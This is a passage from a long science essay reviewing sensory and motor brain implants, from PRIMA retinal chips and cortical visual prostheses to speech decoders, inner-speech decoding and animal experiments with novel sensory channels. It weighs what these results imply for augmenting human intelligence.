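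Rosskothen‐Kuhl and Schnupp therefore suspect that patients' brains have learned to ignore timing because their processors gave them misleading timing for years. If so, plasticity has made these patients worse at using a correct signal. Some evidence from children supports this. In one study, half of the children whose processors preserved some timing information had thresholds well below 1,000 microseconds, while those with other processors showed no sensitivity. But these studies are small, and the benefits in everyday use have been modest. Rats are also deaf for a much shorter time than people before they receive an implant, so the experiment does not rule out a critical period in humans. A more direct test would be to give deafened rats ordinary processors for a long time and see whether their sensitivity disappears.

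The age limit for learning to understand speech through an implant seems stricter than the one for learning to tell whether a sound comes from the left or the right. People born deaf who receive their first implant as adults usually become aware of sounds but seldom learn to follow speech by ear alone, whereas children who receive one early often do. A likely reason is that the circuit for comparing sounds between the two ears largely develops on its own, while understanding speech depends on years of early exposure to a language. An adult who loses her hearing has already had those years and only has to match the implant's distorted sounds to words she knows. Someone who received an implant for an entirely new kind of information would be more like the adult who was born deaf.

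### A chip under the retina

PRIMA, an eye implant, also relies on a system that the patient built up over a lifetime. It treats geographic atrophy, an advanced form of age-related macular degeneration that kills the light-sensitive cells in the centre of the retina. Patients lose their central vision but keep their side vision.

A surgeon places a chip 2 millimetres wide under the damaged patch of retina. A pair of glasses carries a camera and a projector, which casts the camera's image onto the chip in near-infrared light. Each of the chip's 378 pixels converts the light into pulses of current, which stimulate the bipolar cells, the stage of the retina after the light-sensing cells. The bipolar cells pass the signal through the rest of the retina to the optic nerve. The designers needed to preserve the layout of the image, but they could leave much of the encoding to the surviving cells.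 An earlier implant, Argus II, stimulated the retina's output cells instead. It also excited fibres from elsewhere in the retina, which distorted the image.

*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in 38 people, with an average age of 79, at 17 centres in five European countries. Vision in the treated eye was 20/320 or worse, meaning that they had to be within 20 feet of something that a person with normal sight could make out from 320 feet. Everyone received the implant, so the researchers compared each person's sight before and after surgery.

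A year later, the researchers could test 32 of the 38 patients. Three had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable. Of the 32, 26 could read at least 10 more letters on a standard eye chart than before. The average gain was 25.5 letters, or about five lines, and the largest was 59. Without the glasses, the patients saw no better than before, so natural recovery probably doesn't explain the gains.

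However, much of the gain comes from the camera's zoom. Without zoom or image processing, average acuity through the implant was 20/417, which is the limit set by the size of the pixels and about the same as the patients' remaining side vision. A tenfold zoom turns 20/417 into roughly 20/42, the finest print that Holz and colleagues report anyone reading, but it shows less of the page at a time. PRIMA appears to do better than other magnifying devices for people with low vision, which typically add about 12 letters, although the figures come from different studies. PRIMA also leaves side vision at its normal size.

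Some of the improvement came after the first six months. At that point, 20 of 35 patients had gained at least 10 letters, a smaller share than at a year. The trial cannot show whether their brains were learning to interpret the signals or they were becoming more skilled with the zoom and brightness controls. Most patients (27 of 32) said they used the device to read letters, numbers or words at home. Patients' answers to a questionnaire about daily life showed no change, but Holz and colleagues note that the trial was too small to detect one reliably.

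Nineteen patients, half of the total, had 26 serious adverse events between them. Raised pressure in the eye was the most common. Most events occurred within two months of surgery and cleared up within another two, but four were severe, including a detached retina. Over the year, the damaged area grew by 8.5 square millimetres in treated eyes and 2.5 in the other eyes, though natural acuity did not fall. Science Corporation, which makes PRIMA, helped fund the trial, designed it and analysed the data. A safety monitoring board concluded from the results that the benefits outweighed the risks.

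### Electrodes in the visual cortex

A retinal chip cannot help someone whose optic nerve has failed, so engineers instead stimulate the visual cortex, at the back of the brain, directly with electrodes. Neighbouring points in the visual field correspond to neighbouring points on the cortex, so current from one electrode usually produces a spot of light, called a phosphene, in a roughly predictable place.

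Phosphenes cannot simply be added together like pixels, because neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, movement and other features, and an electrode cannot activate them selectively. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a 2026 review, concludes that phosphenes alone are still far from reproducing the structure of natural vision. Some researchers are therefore working on the stimulation patterns as well as the number of electrodes. In monkeys with 1,024 electrodes, one group stimulated sites in sequence to suggest a direction of movement, which the monkeys identified with 70 to 80 per cent accuracy.

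The longest recent human study concerns Orion, a grid of 60 electrodes on the surface of the cortex, connected wirelessly to a camera on a pair of glasses. Koff (2026) describes the six-year results in *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics*. Six blind people received the device in 2018 and 2019. They were better at locating a fist-sized target and identifying the movement of a bar when the device was switched on. One person had a seizure early in the study, and fewer than 4 per cent of the electrodes failed. Surgeons have since removed four of the six devices.

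Electrodes that pierce the cortex need less current and can sit closer together. In the CORTIVIS study, a woman who had been blind for 16 years had 96 of them implanted for six months. According to *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*, 88 produced phosphenes, and electrodes only 0.4 millimetres apart could produce separate phosphenes. After training, she recognised some letters, including I, L, C, V and O. *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* reports that two blind men in a trial at Rush University in Chicago have 400 and 512 electrodes. The larger number of electrodes does not by itself show that they see more.

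*The unexpected sight* describes a man who had been completely blind for more than three years because of damage to both optic nerves. After researchers began stimulating his visual cortex, some of his natural sight returned, and he could read large characters and words. The stimulation may have helped surviving connections work again, but with only one patient, researchers can't rule out that he would have recovered anyway.

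Neuralink's version, Blindsight, has not reached this stage. On 3 December 2026, Elon Musk wrote that the first implant was "coming soon". Pplware's *Como Elon Musk quer devolver a visão aos cegos “em breve”* found no announcement of a human implant and no Neuralink vision study in the US register of clinical trials. Musk had expected the first implant in 2025, and in January 2026 he said the company was only waiting for regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration named Blindsight a "breakthrough device" in 2024. Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026) notes that this status eases development and review but is not an approval.

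The public evidence comes from monkeys. According to Veja's *Neuralink, de Musk, diz que implante para devolver visão a cegos*, a Neuralink engineer said that stimulation made one monkey look towards an artificial target in at least two thirds of trials. This suggests that the monkey saw something in a particular place, but not that it could recognise a shape. Ione Fine, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, thinks such a device could have important benefits for blind people but is unlikely to give them anything like natural vision.

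Musk compares the first version of Blindsight to Atari graphics. He expects later versions to surpass natural sight, with infrared, ultraviolet and even radar vision, which would be augmentation. Bostrom's objection to unnecessary surgery applies here, since sighted people can already see infrared images through goggles. Musk also says Blindsight will let people born blind see for the first time. The experience of adults born deaf is a reason to doubt this, because a visual cortex that has never received input from the eyes may be unable to interpret phosphenes.

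### Touch for a robotic hand

Touch implants have produced a clearer gain with a much simpler signal. *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control* (Flesher and colleagues, 2021) describes a man with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) who already controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. He also had electrodes in his somatosensory cortex, the neighbouring strip that receives signals from the skin and contains a map of the body. When current flowed through these electrodes, he felt touch on his own palm and fingers.

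The researchers linked force on the robot's index finger to the electrodes whose stimulation he felt in his own index finger, and force on its middle finger to those whose stimulation he felt in his other fingers. The current increased linearly with the force. He then had to pick up objects and place them on a platform as quickly as possible, in a version of a standard clinical test of arm function.

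Adding touch to sight cut his median time from 20.9 seconds to 10.2, mostly because he spent less time trying to grasp the object. The sensations were a poor copy of natural touch. *Historical perspectives, challenges, and future directions of implantable brain-computer interfaces* reports that participants in studies of this kind describe pressure, squeezing, tapping and vibration. Robert Gaunt, one of the study's senior researchers, called the restored sensation "limited and imperfect" in Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news service. But the man could see the object throughout and lacked a signal that he had made contact, so even a crude sensation helped because it came at the right moment and in the right finger. The study had only one participant, and he was still slower than a person using a healthy hand, who can usually move such objects in a few seconds.

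### What designers copied and what users learned

The designers of all these implants copied a known layout: frequency along the cochlea, the image on the retina, the visual field across the visual cortex, or the body across the somatosensory cortex. They asked users what they heard, saw or felt, and adjusted the current accordingly. None of them needed a full model of the brain, which supports the access premise. But a layout alone did not produce good results. The cochlear implant improved when Wilson changed the pulses, and PRIMA avoids a distortion that occurred with Argus II by stimulating an earlier stage of the retina.

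The user's brain did most of the learning. This is clearest for speech through a cochlear implant. The man with the robotic hand, however, did not have to learn which finger a signal stood for. In both cases, the brain already had a use for the information. All of the devices leave their users with poorer hearing, sight or touch than a healthy person, so they count as restoration.

Sensory implants are an uncertain guide to raising intelligence, because scientists have no map of reasoning comparable to their maps of the senses. They can map a sense by presenting a tone, a light or a touch and recording where the brain responds.

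## Implants that decode movement and speech

The user of a motor cortex implant has much less to learn than the user of a cochlear implant. She tries to do something she has done all her life, such as say a word, and a computer learns which neural activity goes with the attempt.

Much of the progress has come from changing what users attempt. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* reports that people who selected letters with a cursor typed about 8 words a minute, while a paralysed patient who imagined writing with a pen reached 18, with 94 per cent accuracy before autocorrection. Speech should be faster still, but only if the computer can recognise whole words. In *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*, a participant who spelled by silently attempting code words, such as "alpha" for a, produced 29 characters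 a minute, or about 6 words.

### How a speech decoder works

Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, described what they believed was the first successful decoder with a large vocabulary. Later teams have kept its basic design. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a recent version, which works roughly as follows:

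1. The user tries to speak, and 256 electrodes in the speech area of his motor cortex pick up the activity of nearby neurons. Every 20 milliseconds, the computer counts the spikes on each electrode and measures the power of the signal at the frequencies where spikes occur. This gives it 512 numbers.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses the latest numbers to calculate how likely it is that the user is attempting each of the 39 phonemes (basic speech sounds) of American English, or is silent.
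3. A language model, which contains statistics on which words tend to follow each other, combines these probabilities to find the likeliest words from a vocabulary of 125,000. They appear on the screen while the user is still speaking.
4. When he finishes, a large language model re-ranks the best candidate sentences. This final stage usually takes about two seconds. The computer can then read the sentence aloud in a copy of the user's former voice.

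When the user attempts a training sentence, researchers know which phonemes it contains, but not when he attempted each one, because his speech is unintelligible. The training method deals with this by adding up the probabilities of every possible timing:

P(sentence) = Σ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T), summed over all timings

Here p₁ is the probability that the network gives to the phoneme a particular timing puts at the first time step, and so on up to the last step, T. For the word "no", one timing might give three steps to the n and two to the o, and another two to the n and three to the o. The computer adjusts the network to make the total as high as possible for the sentences the user attempted. Speech therefore provides the kind of defined target that Schwartz could not find for cognition.

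The signals drift from day to day, so a decoder gradually becomes less accurate. Willett and colleagues therefore retrained theirs each day, after their participant had attempted 260 to 480 sentences. Collecting the data and retraining the network took an average of 140 minutes, including breaks. When they tested the decoder without training it on that day's sentences, it got 30 per cent of words wrong, compared with 24 per cent in normal use.

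The decoder that Card and colleagues describe in 2026 retrains itself in the background while the user talks. It sets aside about a third of the new sentences as a test, and keeps a change only if it performs better on them. The user needs to repeat no more than 20 prompted sentences a day, and sometimes none. Electrodes on the surface of the brain may give steadier signals. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, one person with a surface implant used a decoder for three months without retraining it, at a median accuracy of about 91 per cent, but the decoder only had to distinguish six commands.

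### From the laboratory to the home

Willett's participant was a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. She could still make sounds, but not intelligible speech. With the implant she communicated at 62 words a minute, more than three times the speed of imagined handwriting. The decoder got 9.1 per cent of words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words and 23.8 per cent with 125,000.

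Sabes had told Urban that engineers could decode what they needed without understanding the brain's computations. In MIT Technology Review's *An ALS patient set a record for communicating via a brain implant* (2023), he said it was a big discovery that just a few neurons contained enough information for a program to predict the woman's words with good accuracy.

A year later, Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) reported far fewer errors in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*. Their participant, Casey Harrell, a man with ALS, received 256 electrodes. After 30 minutes of training data on the first day, the decoder got 0.4 per cent of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary. On the second day, the team expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and the error rate was 9.8 per cent, later settling at about 2.5 per cent at 32 words a minute. For comparison, the team cites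 error rates of about 5 per cent for dictation software and 1 to 2 per cent for healthy people reading a paragraph aloud. "We can basically call it perfect," Christian Herff, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University who was not involved, told Scientific American (*Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*).

Harrell has found the implant very useful at home, though it appears less accurate there than in tests. In their 2026 paper, Card and colleagues report that he used it for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, mostly without a researcher present. He communicated almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. The latest version of the decoder got 99.2 per cent of words right when he repeated prompted sentences, but only 53 per cent of the sentences he composed himself came out completely correct. He corrected another 13 per cent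 and rated 26 per cent "mostly correct", which he took to mean that at least about two thirds of the words were right.

Small differences in word accuracy add up over a sentence. Harrell's sentences averaged about 11 words. If each word had an independent 99.2 per cent chance of being right, about 92 per cent of 11-word sentences would contain no mistakes. In the tests, the decoder exceeded 99 per cent accuracy when he tried to voice the words, at 31 a minute. He found mouthing them silently less tiring, and it raised his speed to 50 words a minute but lowered accuracy to 96.5 per cent. By the same calculation, only 68 per cent of 11-word sentences would then be free of mistakes. Fatigue and the choice of topic also affected his results at home, and he used older versions of the decoder for most of the study.

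### How much the language model contributes

A decoder of this kind picks the sentence with the highest score. In simplified form:

score = log P(signals | sentence) + α × log P(sentence)

The first term measures how well the sentence fits the neural activity, and the second how common such a sentence is in English. The constant α sets how much weight the language model gets.

Suppose a user tries to say "I ate a pear". The lips make both p and b, and Willett's network tended to confuse phonemes that people articulate in similar ways. If the signals favour "bear" by 3 to 2, but the language model makes "pear" 50 times more likely after "I ate a", the combined odds favour "pear" by about 33 to 1 (with α set to 1). The computer gets the sentence right even though the network got the phoneme wrong, but it would make a mistake on the rare occasion when the user meant "bear".

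Willett and colleagues report that their network got 19.7 per cent of phonemes wrong before the language model made any corrections. If these errors were independent, about 58 per cent of four-phoneme words would contain at least one. After the language model's corrections, 23.8 per cent of all words were wrong. By this rough estimate, the language model corrected more than half of the wrong words.

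Their other tests support this. When they limited the vocabulary to 50 words, the network made phoneme errors no less often, but the share of wrong words fell to 9.1 per cent. When they applied a better language model to the same large-vocabulary recordings, the share of wrong words fell from 23.8 to 17.4 per cent.

A language model can only repair a signal that is already mostly right. Willett and colleagues note that the network often produced sensible strings of phonemes on its own, and that doubling the number of electrodes cut word errors by over 40 per cent. Harrell had twice as many useful electrodes as the woman in their study. Based on that trend, his error rate would have been about 14 per cent, but it was 2.5 per cent. Better software, more training data or differences between the two people must account for the rest of the improvement.

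Harrell also tried a system that turned his neural activity directly into sound. Wairagkar, Card and colleagues describe it in *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025). They wanted him to hear his voice as he spoke and to control its expression. He could change his intonation and sing short melodies. According to Naddaf (2025), he could also stress a particular word in a sentence. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* puts the delay at less than 10 milliseconds, so the system has no time to wait for the rest of a word and correct its start.

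This makes the speech harder to understand. *A neural brain implant provides near instantaneous speech* reports that listeners always matched a recording to the right transcript when they had six to choose from. When they had to write down the words without any options, they got nearly 44 per cent wrong. The comparison with text is not exact, because faults in the synthetic voice also cause errors, and listeners use their knowledge of English to guess unclear words. But it suggests that Harrell's nearly perfect text depends a good deal on the software using a whole sentence as context.

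### Broca's area and the textbook account

In 1861, the French surgeon Paul Broca linked a loss of speech to damage in part of the left frontal lobe. Traditional accounts give this region, now called Broca's area, a leading role in producing speech. Willett and colleagues put two of their four electrode arrays in area 44, which is part of Broca's area, and the other two in area 6v, a strip of premotor cortex that helps control the face and mouth.

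When the woman attempted one of 50 words, a simple classifier could identify the word from activity in area 6v with 94 per cent accuracy. Accuracy from area 44 was below 12 per cent for words, phonemes and facial movements. The team therefore built the speech decoder using only the 128 electrodes in area 6v.

This is good evidence that engineers can succeed with a wrong or incomplete theory. They could measure which electrodes were useful without knowing why the others were not. But because the team followed the textbook account, half of the woman's electrodes contributed nothing to decoding her speech. If the team had put all four arrays in area 44, the decoder would probably have failed however much they trained it. Engineers can build a decoder without understanding the mechanism, but the electrodes still have to be where the information is. Card and colleagues placed all four of Harrell's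 arrays along the precentral gyrus, the fold that contains area 6v and the motor cortex.

Broca's area may still have a role in language, since the result comes from two small arrays in one person responding to prompts. The area might help people choose words or put a sentence together, which the tests would not have revealed.

The motor cortex is also less neatly divided than the usual map suggests. Willett and colleagues found signals for the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx mixed together in each array, although earlier recordings from the brain's surface had suggested that different parts of the speech area control them. Each array measured only 3.2 millimetres across, so a small patch of cortex was enough to decode speech. Harrell could also control a cursor by imagining hand movements, although his electrodes were in the speech area. He did about as well as people with electrodes in the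 hand area.

The decoder then helped the science in one respect, as Sabes had predicted. Willett and colleagues examined which patterns of neural activity their trained network associated with each phoneme. Sounds that people make in similar ways had similar patterns, and for consonants the similarities correlated at 0.61 with measurements of a healthy speaker's mouth. The woman's brain had kept a detailed plan for each sound years after she lost the ability to speak clearly.

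### Inner speech

All these systems decode attempts to speak. A system that decoded inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, would spare users the effort of trying to speak and might come closer to reading their thoughts. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues looked for inner speech in four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, including Harrell and the woman from Willett's study (*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, 2025).

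Imagining a word produced a similar but weaker pattern of brain activity to trying to say it. Three participants used a decoder to turn imagined sentences into text in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder got between 14 and 33 per cent of the words wrong. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two people tried, it got between 26 and 54 per cent wrong. The participants still preferred inner speech because it took less physical effort. It could eventually be faster too, since weak muscles and laboured breathing would no longer limit the speed.

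In these tests, the participants imagined sentences the researchers had given them. To see whether the implant could also pick up private thoughts, Kunz and colleagues set tasks in which people tend to talk to themselves without being told to. In one, the woman memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, before moving a joystick in those directions. The researchers could identify the arrows from activity in her speech area more accurately than chance. They could not when she had to copy a line drawing with the same movements, presumably because she remembered it as a picture. In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes, and the numbers the decoder produced tended to rise as they counted.

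The decoder did not work for open-ended thinking. When participants thought about, for example, a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues did not publish the phrases because they could not tell whether the phrases matched what participants had been thinking. A language model makes this harder to judge, since it can produce plausible English from a signal that contains very little information. Some thinking may also not involve words.

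Inner speech is clear enough in these recordings to raise privacy concerns. A decoder trained only on attempted speech still decoded imagined sentences with better-than-chance accuracy. Kunz and colleagues tested a lock designed to open only when the user imagined a particular keyword, and it responded correctly 98.75 per cent of the time. Researchers can also train decoders to treat inner speech as silence, because attempting a word produces a distinct signal of intent, which was present even in a man who could move only his eyes.

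### Neuralink's result and ordinary conversation

Neuralink began with cursor control and then moved on to typing and speech. In January 2026, Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reported that participants had typed 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and that the company was aiming for 140 through a new speech trial, VOICE. Τα Νέα's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes how the company trained a decoder for the trial's second participant, Kenneth Shock, who has ALS. He spoke sentences aloud, then mouthed them, then imagined them without moving.

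On 28 October 2026, Neuralink announced that one participant in the trial had reached 75 words a minute, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) calls the results preliminary and contrasts them with academic teams' peer-reviewed papers. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* adds that this is an early result from one person, achieved in the first week of use. It may not hold for other users, or for the same user in conversation at home.

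*From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* cites an earlier participant who reached 78 words a minute with electrodes on the surface of the brain, but a quarter of the words were wrong. If Neuralink's figures hold up, its advance is reaching that speed with far fewer errors.

| System | Electrodes | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 128 in area 6v | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
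| Earlier surface implant | A grid on the cortex | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | 256 in the cortex | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, silent mouthing | 256 in the cortex | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Neuralink, 2026, one early result | Neuralink's N1 implant | 125,000 | 75 | 5.8% |
| Healthy speaker | None | Unrestricted | About 160 in conversation | 1 to 2% when reading aloud |

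Two days after the announcement, Musk wrote that output through the implant would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". Neuralink's best published speed is less than half that of ordinary conversation. Better decoders and inner speech might raise it to conversational speed, but a speech decoder can't produce words faster than the user can form them. To go much faster than that, Neuralink would have to decode something other than speech, and the experiments on open-ended thinking give little reason to expect this soon.

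### Commands to the muscles

The designers of these systems knew roughly where the brain controls speech, and they knew that words consist of phonemes, which linguists had identified by studying language rather than the brain. Knowing the phonemes helped a great deal, because a network that recognises 39 sounds does not need separate examples of 125,000 words. The designers did not need to know how a person chooses a word, or how the neurons in area 6v work together to move the tongue.

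The computer did most of the learning. Harrell's decoder worked on the first day, too soon for practice to have changed his brain much. He did adjust over the following months, for example by switching to mouthing words silently. He also stopped imagining hand movements to control the cursor and said he relied on "intuition" instead.

Harrell communicates much faster with the implant than he did with a mouse that followed his head movements, which let him produce about 6 words a minute. A healthy person would be worse off using the implant to communicate, because she can already talk nearly three times as fast as Harrell does with it. Even Harrell did not always need electrodes in his brain to control a computer. The implant was faster than an eye tracker for selecting small targets, but the eye tracker was faster for large ones.

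These decoders restore communication without improving the thinking behind it. Popular Science's *Brain implant helps woman with paralysis speak with her own voice again* describes a system that Littlejohn and colleagues developed in 2025 for a woman named Ann. She silently mouths sentences from a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and the computer streams them as speech in a voice based on recordings from before her injury. Cheol Jun Cho, one of the researchers, said that "what we're decoding is after a thought has happened", when the speaker has already chosen the words and how to move her mouth. Even a perfect version would let Ann express her thoughts sooner but would not help her form them.

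## Experiments that give the brain a new channel

Many hopes for raising intelligence depend on the brain learning on its own to interpret signals from an unfamiliar source. A speech decoder requires little such learning from its user. People do adapt to cochlear implants, but these deliver a crude version of what ears normally provide. Several laboratories have run harder tests on animals, using information that the species has no sense for or a code that the researchers invented.

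### Infrared light through the touch cortex

Rats cannot normally see infrared light. Thomson, Carra and Nicolelis (2013), in *Perceiving invisible light through a somatosensory cortical prosthesis*, gave six adult rats a way to detect it. The rats first learned that when a visible light came on at one of three ports in a round chamber, they could get water by poking their nose into that port. The researchers then fixed an infrared sensor to each rat's head and put electrodes in the part of the somatosensory cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. The electrodes delivered pulses of current, which came faster as the rat approached an infrared lamp or turned to face it, up to 400 times a second.

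At first the rats poked the ports at random and sometimes scratched their faces, apparently because the current felt like a touch. The researchers followed the infrared signal with visible light to help the rats connect the two, then gradually phased out the visible light. The rats took 26 days on average to choose the correct port more than 70 per cent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 41 per cent to 93 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Without being trained to, they also began to sweep their heads from side to side to sample the signal. When the researchers switched off the current but left the infrared lamps on, accuracy in two rats fell from 69 per cent to 8 per cent, mostly because they stopped choosing a port.

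Healthy rats cannot do this, so it counts as augmentation, but the rats received very little information. If their mistakes fell equally on the two wrong ports, each choice at 93 per cent accuracy reflected this much information about where the light was:

log₂ 3 + 0.93 log₂ 0.93 + 0.07 log₂ 0.035 ≈ 1.15 bits

The two rats whose speed the researchers measured eventually took about 1.3 seconds to choose correctly, a rate of a little under one bit per second. The rats may have been able to sense more than the task used, but the experiment did not demonstrate a higher rate.

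Later versions had four sensors around the head, each connected to a different spot in the cortex. Rats learned much faster with these versions. Thomson, Zea and colleagues compared several arrangements in *Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function* (2017).

| Sensors | Where the current went | Trained on visible light first? | Rats | Average days to reach 85% correct |
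|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Touch cortex | Yes | 4 | 22.3 |
| Four | Touch cortex | Yes | 15 | 3.8 |
| Four | Visual cortex | Yes | 6 | 1.3 |
| Four | Touch cortex | No | 3 | 4.3 |
| Four | Visual cortex | No | 3 | 4.0 |

A rat with one sensor has to turn its head and compare signals to find the lamp, whereas four sensors indicate the direction at once. The table shows faster learning when the signals went to the visual cortex, but this advantage disappeared in rats that had not practised with visible light. The fast learners were therefore probably reusing what they had learned in that earlier task, rather than benefiting from a better place for information about light. With only three untrained rats in each group, the experiment could still have missed a modest difference between the two areas.

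The arrangement of the signals mattered too. Hartmann, Thomson and colleagues (2016) found in *Embedding a Panoramic Representation of Infrared Light* that rats learned faster when the layout of the sensors matched the brain's map of the whiskers. According to *Augmenting the Senses*, Neuronline's summary of the experiment, the team also swapped the left and right sensors in trained rats. At first the rats turned left when a lamp on their right came on, but they learned the new arrangement within a day or two.

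### Whether the rats kept their sense of touch

A new channel would not be worth adding if it damaged an existing sense. In the 2013 experiment, 83 per cent of the 76 neurons recorded in the touch cortex still responded when a puff of air moved the whiskers. But these responses don't establish that the rats could still use their sense of touch well, which the team had not yet tested.

The 2017 experiment tested whether using the implant impaired touch. Eight rats learned to judge the width of a gap with their whiskers. Four then used the infrared implant every day, while the other four did a similar task with visible light. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how well they judged the gap, even after clipping the whiskers that served other parts of the touch cortex. According to the abstract, touch improved in some rats with implants, but the rats without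 current improved about as much, which suggests that the improvement came from practice. Four rats per group are too few to rule out a moderate loss. Thomson and colleagues also cite an experiment in which monkeys that learned to detect current in their visual cortex got worse at detecting things by sight.

The same team tested whether rats could combine the new signal with ordinary vision. The rats had to choose the port where both a visible and an infrared lamp were lit and ignore ports with only one lit. The first three rats struggled and often went to the first infrared lamp they noticed. The researchers then used a larger chamber, made the sensors less sensitive and changed how infrared strength set the pulse rate. With these changes, three new rats reached 85 per cent correct in fewer than four sessions on average.

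Miguel Nicolelis, who led the laboratory, told Neuroscience News (*Neuroprosthesis gives rats the ability to touch infrared light*) that "we could create devices sensitive to any physical energy", including magnetic fields and radio waves. This is plausible, since the brain receives only pulses of current whatever the sensor detects. Such devices would still face Bostrom's objection to unnecessary surgery. Thomson and colleagues took inspiration from experiments in 1969 in which Paul Bach-y-Rita, without surgery, turned camera images into patterns of pressure on the skin of people born blind. The infrared experiments also don't show whether the rats gained something like a new sense or felt a tickle and learned that it meant water.

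### A code that monkeys learned from vision

In the infrared experiments, the pulse rate rose with the strength of the light, which is how many natural senses work. Before Neuralink, Sabes and his colleagues tried a less familiar code in *A learning-based approach to artificial sensory feedback leads to optimal integration* (Dadarlat, O'Doherty and Sabes, 2015). They stimulated monkeys' brains through several electrodes at once, in a pattern that represented where a monkey's hand was in relation to a target it could not see. The pattern changed continuously as the hand moved.

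According to the University of Pittsburgh Brain Institute's *Learning to integrate sensory signals*, the monkeys first learned to reach with visual guidance, then practised with vision and stimulation together. The two signals changed in step, so vision showed the monkeys what each pattern of current meant. Eventually they could reach accurately using stimulation alone, even though the team had not tried to copy the signals that the arm normally sends to the brain.

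They also combined the two signals well when both were available. Suppose vision and stimulation give separate estimates, x_v and x_s, of the distance to the target, with independent errors whose variances are σ_v² and σ_s². The best weighted average is:

estimate = w·x_v + (1 − w)·x_s, where w = σ_s² / (σ_v² + σ_s²)

If the typical error is 2 centimetres for vision and 4 for stimulation, vision should get 80 per cent of the weight. The combined error is then about 1.8 centimetres, slightly smaller than with vision alone. Dadarlat and colleagues found that the monkeys' estimates matched this kind of optimal combination, as people's often do when they combine natural senses. This is stronger evidence of useful learning than a correct choice between two levers, because the monkeys had to judge how much to trust the artificial signal.

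The method works only if another sense can supply the correct answers during training. Neuroscience News (*Study Puts More Natural Movement for Artificial Limbs Within Reach*) reports that the researchers expect it to suit artificial limbs, since the user can see a limb's position and speed. Nobody can see the quality of an argument, so Schwartz's difficulty in defining cognition for a decoder also applies when the brain does the learning.

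Some codes may also be too unnatural to learn. In *Brain-machine interface learning is facilitated by specific patterning of distributed cortical feedback* (Abbasi, Lassagne and colleagues, 2023), mice controlled a virtual cursor with neurons in the motor cortex while researchers used light to stimulate their touch cortex as the cursor moved. The mice learned the task only when the stimulation moved across the touch cortex without jumps in space or time. The rats with swapped sensors had an easier problem because each had only four signals to reassign and could discover their meaning by turning its head.

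### The patterns a brain can readily produce

Learning to control a device with the brain has limits. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) studied them in *Neural constraints on learning*, with two monkeys that moved a cursor using activity in the motor cortex. Two imaginary neurons, A and B, illustrate these limits.

Suppose both neurons usually fire 20 times a second, and a shared input pushes both up to 30 or down to 10. On a graph with A's rate on one axis and B's on the other, nearly all the points lie along a diagonal line. Mathematicians would call this line a manifold, and Sadtler and colleagues call the range of combinations that neurons naturally produce the "intrinsic manifold". Now compare three decoders for sideways speed:

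original: speed = (A − 20) + (B − 20)

reversed: speed = −(A − 20) − (B − 20)

difference: speed = A − B

With the original decoder, raising both rates moves the cursor right and lowering both moves it left. The reversed decoder swaps these directions, so the monkey can still use its old patterns but has to learn to produce each one for the opposite movement. With the difference decoder, both old patterns give a speed of zero. To move the cursor, the monkey must raise A's rate while lowering B's, which is hard when the same input drives both.

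The real experiment used 85 to 91 channels. Each day, the researchers measured how activity on those channels rose and fell together, and found that about ten patterns captured most of the shared variation. The decoder first converted the channels' activity into the strengths of these ten patterns, then converted those strengths into cursor movement. Once a monkey was controlling the cursor well, the researchers changed one of these two conversions without warning. Changing how patterns moved the cursor kept the decoder inside the manifold, like reversing the decoder in the example, while changing how channels formed patterns took it outside, like decoding the difference.

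Both kinds of change made the monkeys much worse at first. They usually regained good control within a session of several hundred attempts when the change was inside the manifold (42 sessions), but mostly did not when it was outside (54 sessions). The researchers also brought back the original decoder to look for traces of learning. After an inside change, the monkeys briefly struggled with the original decoder, a sign that they had adapted to the changed one. After an outside change, they returned to normal immediately, which suggests they had learned little.

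The difference in learning remained when Sadtler and colleagues matched the two kinds of change on three measures of difficulty: how much they disrupted performance at first, how far the new decoder lay from the old one, and how much individual neurons had to change their preferred directions. The difference also didn't shrink over the course of the study, so the monkeys had not become better at learning outside changes in general.

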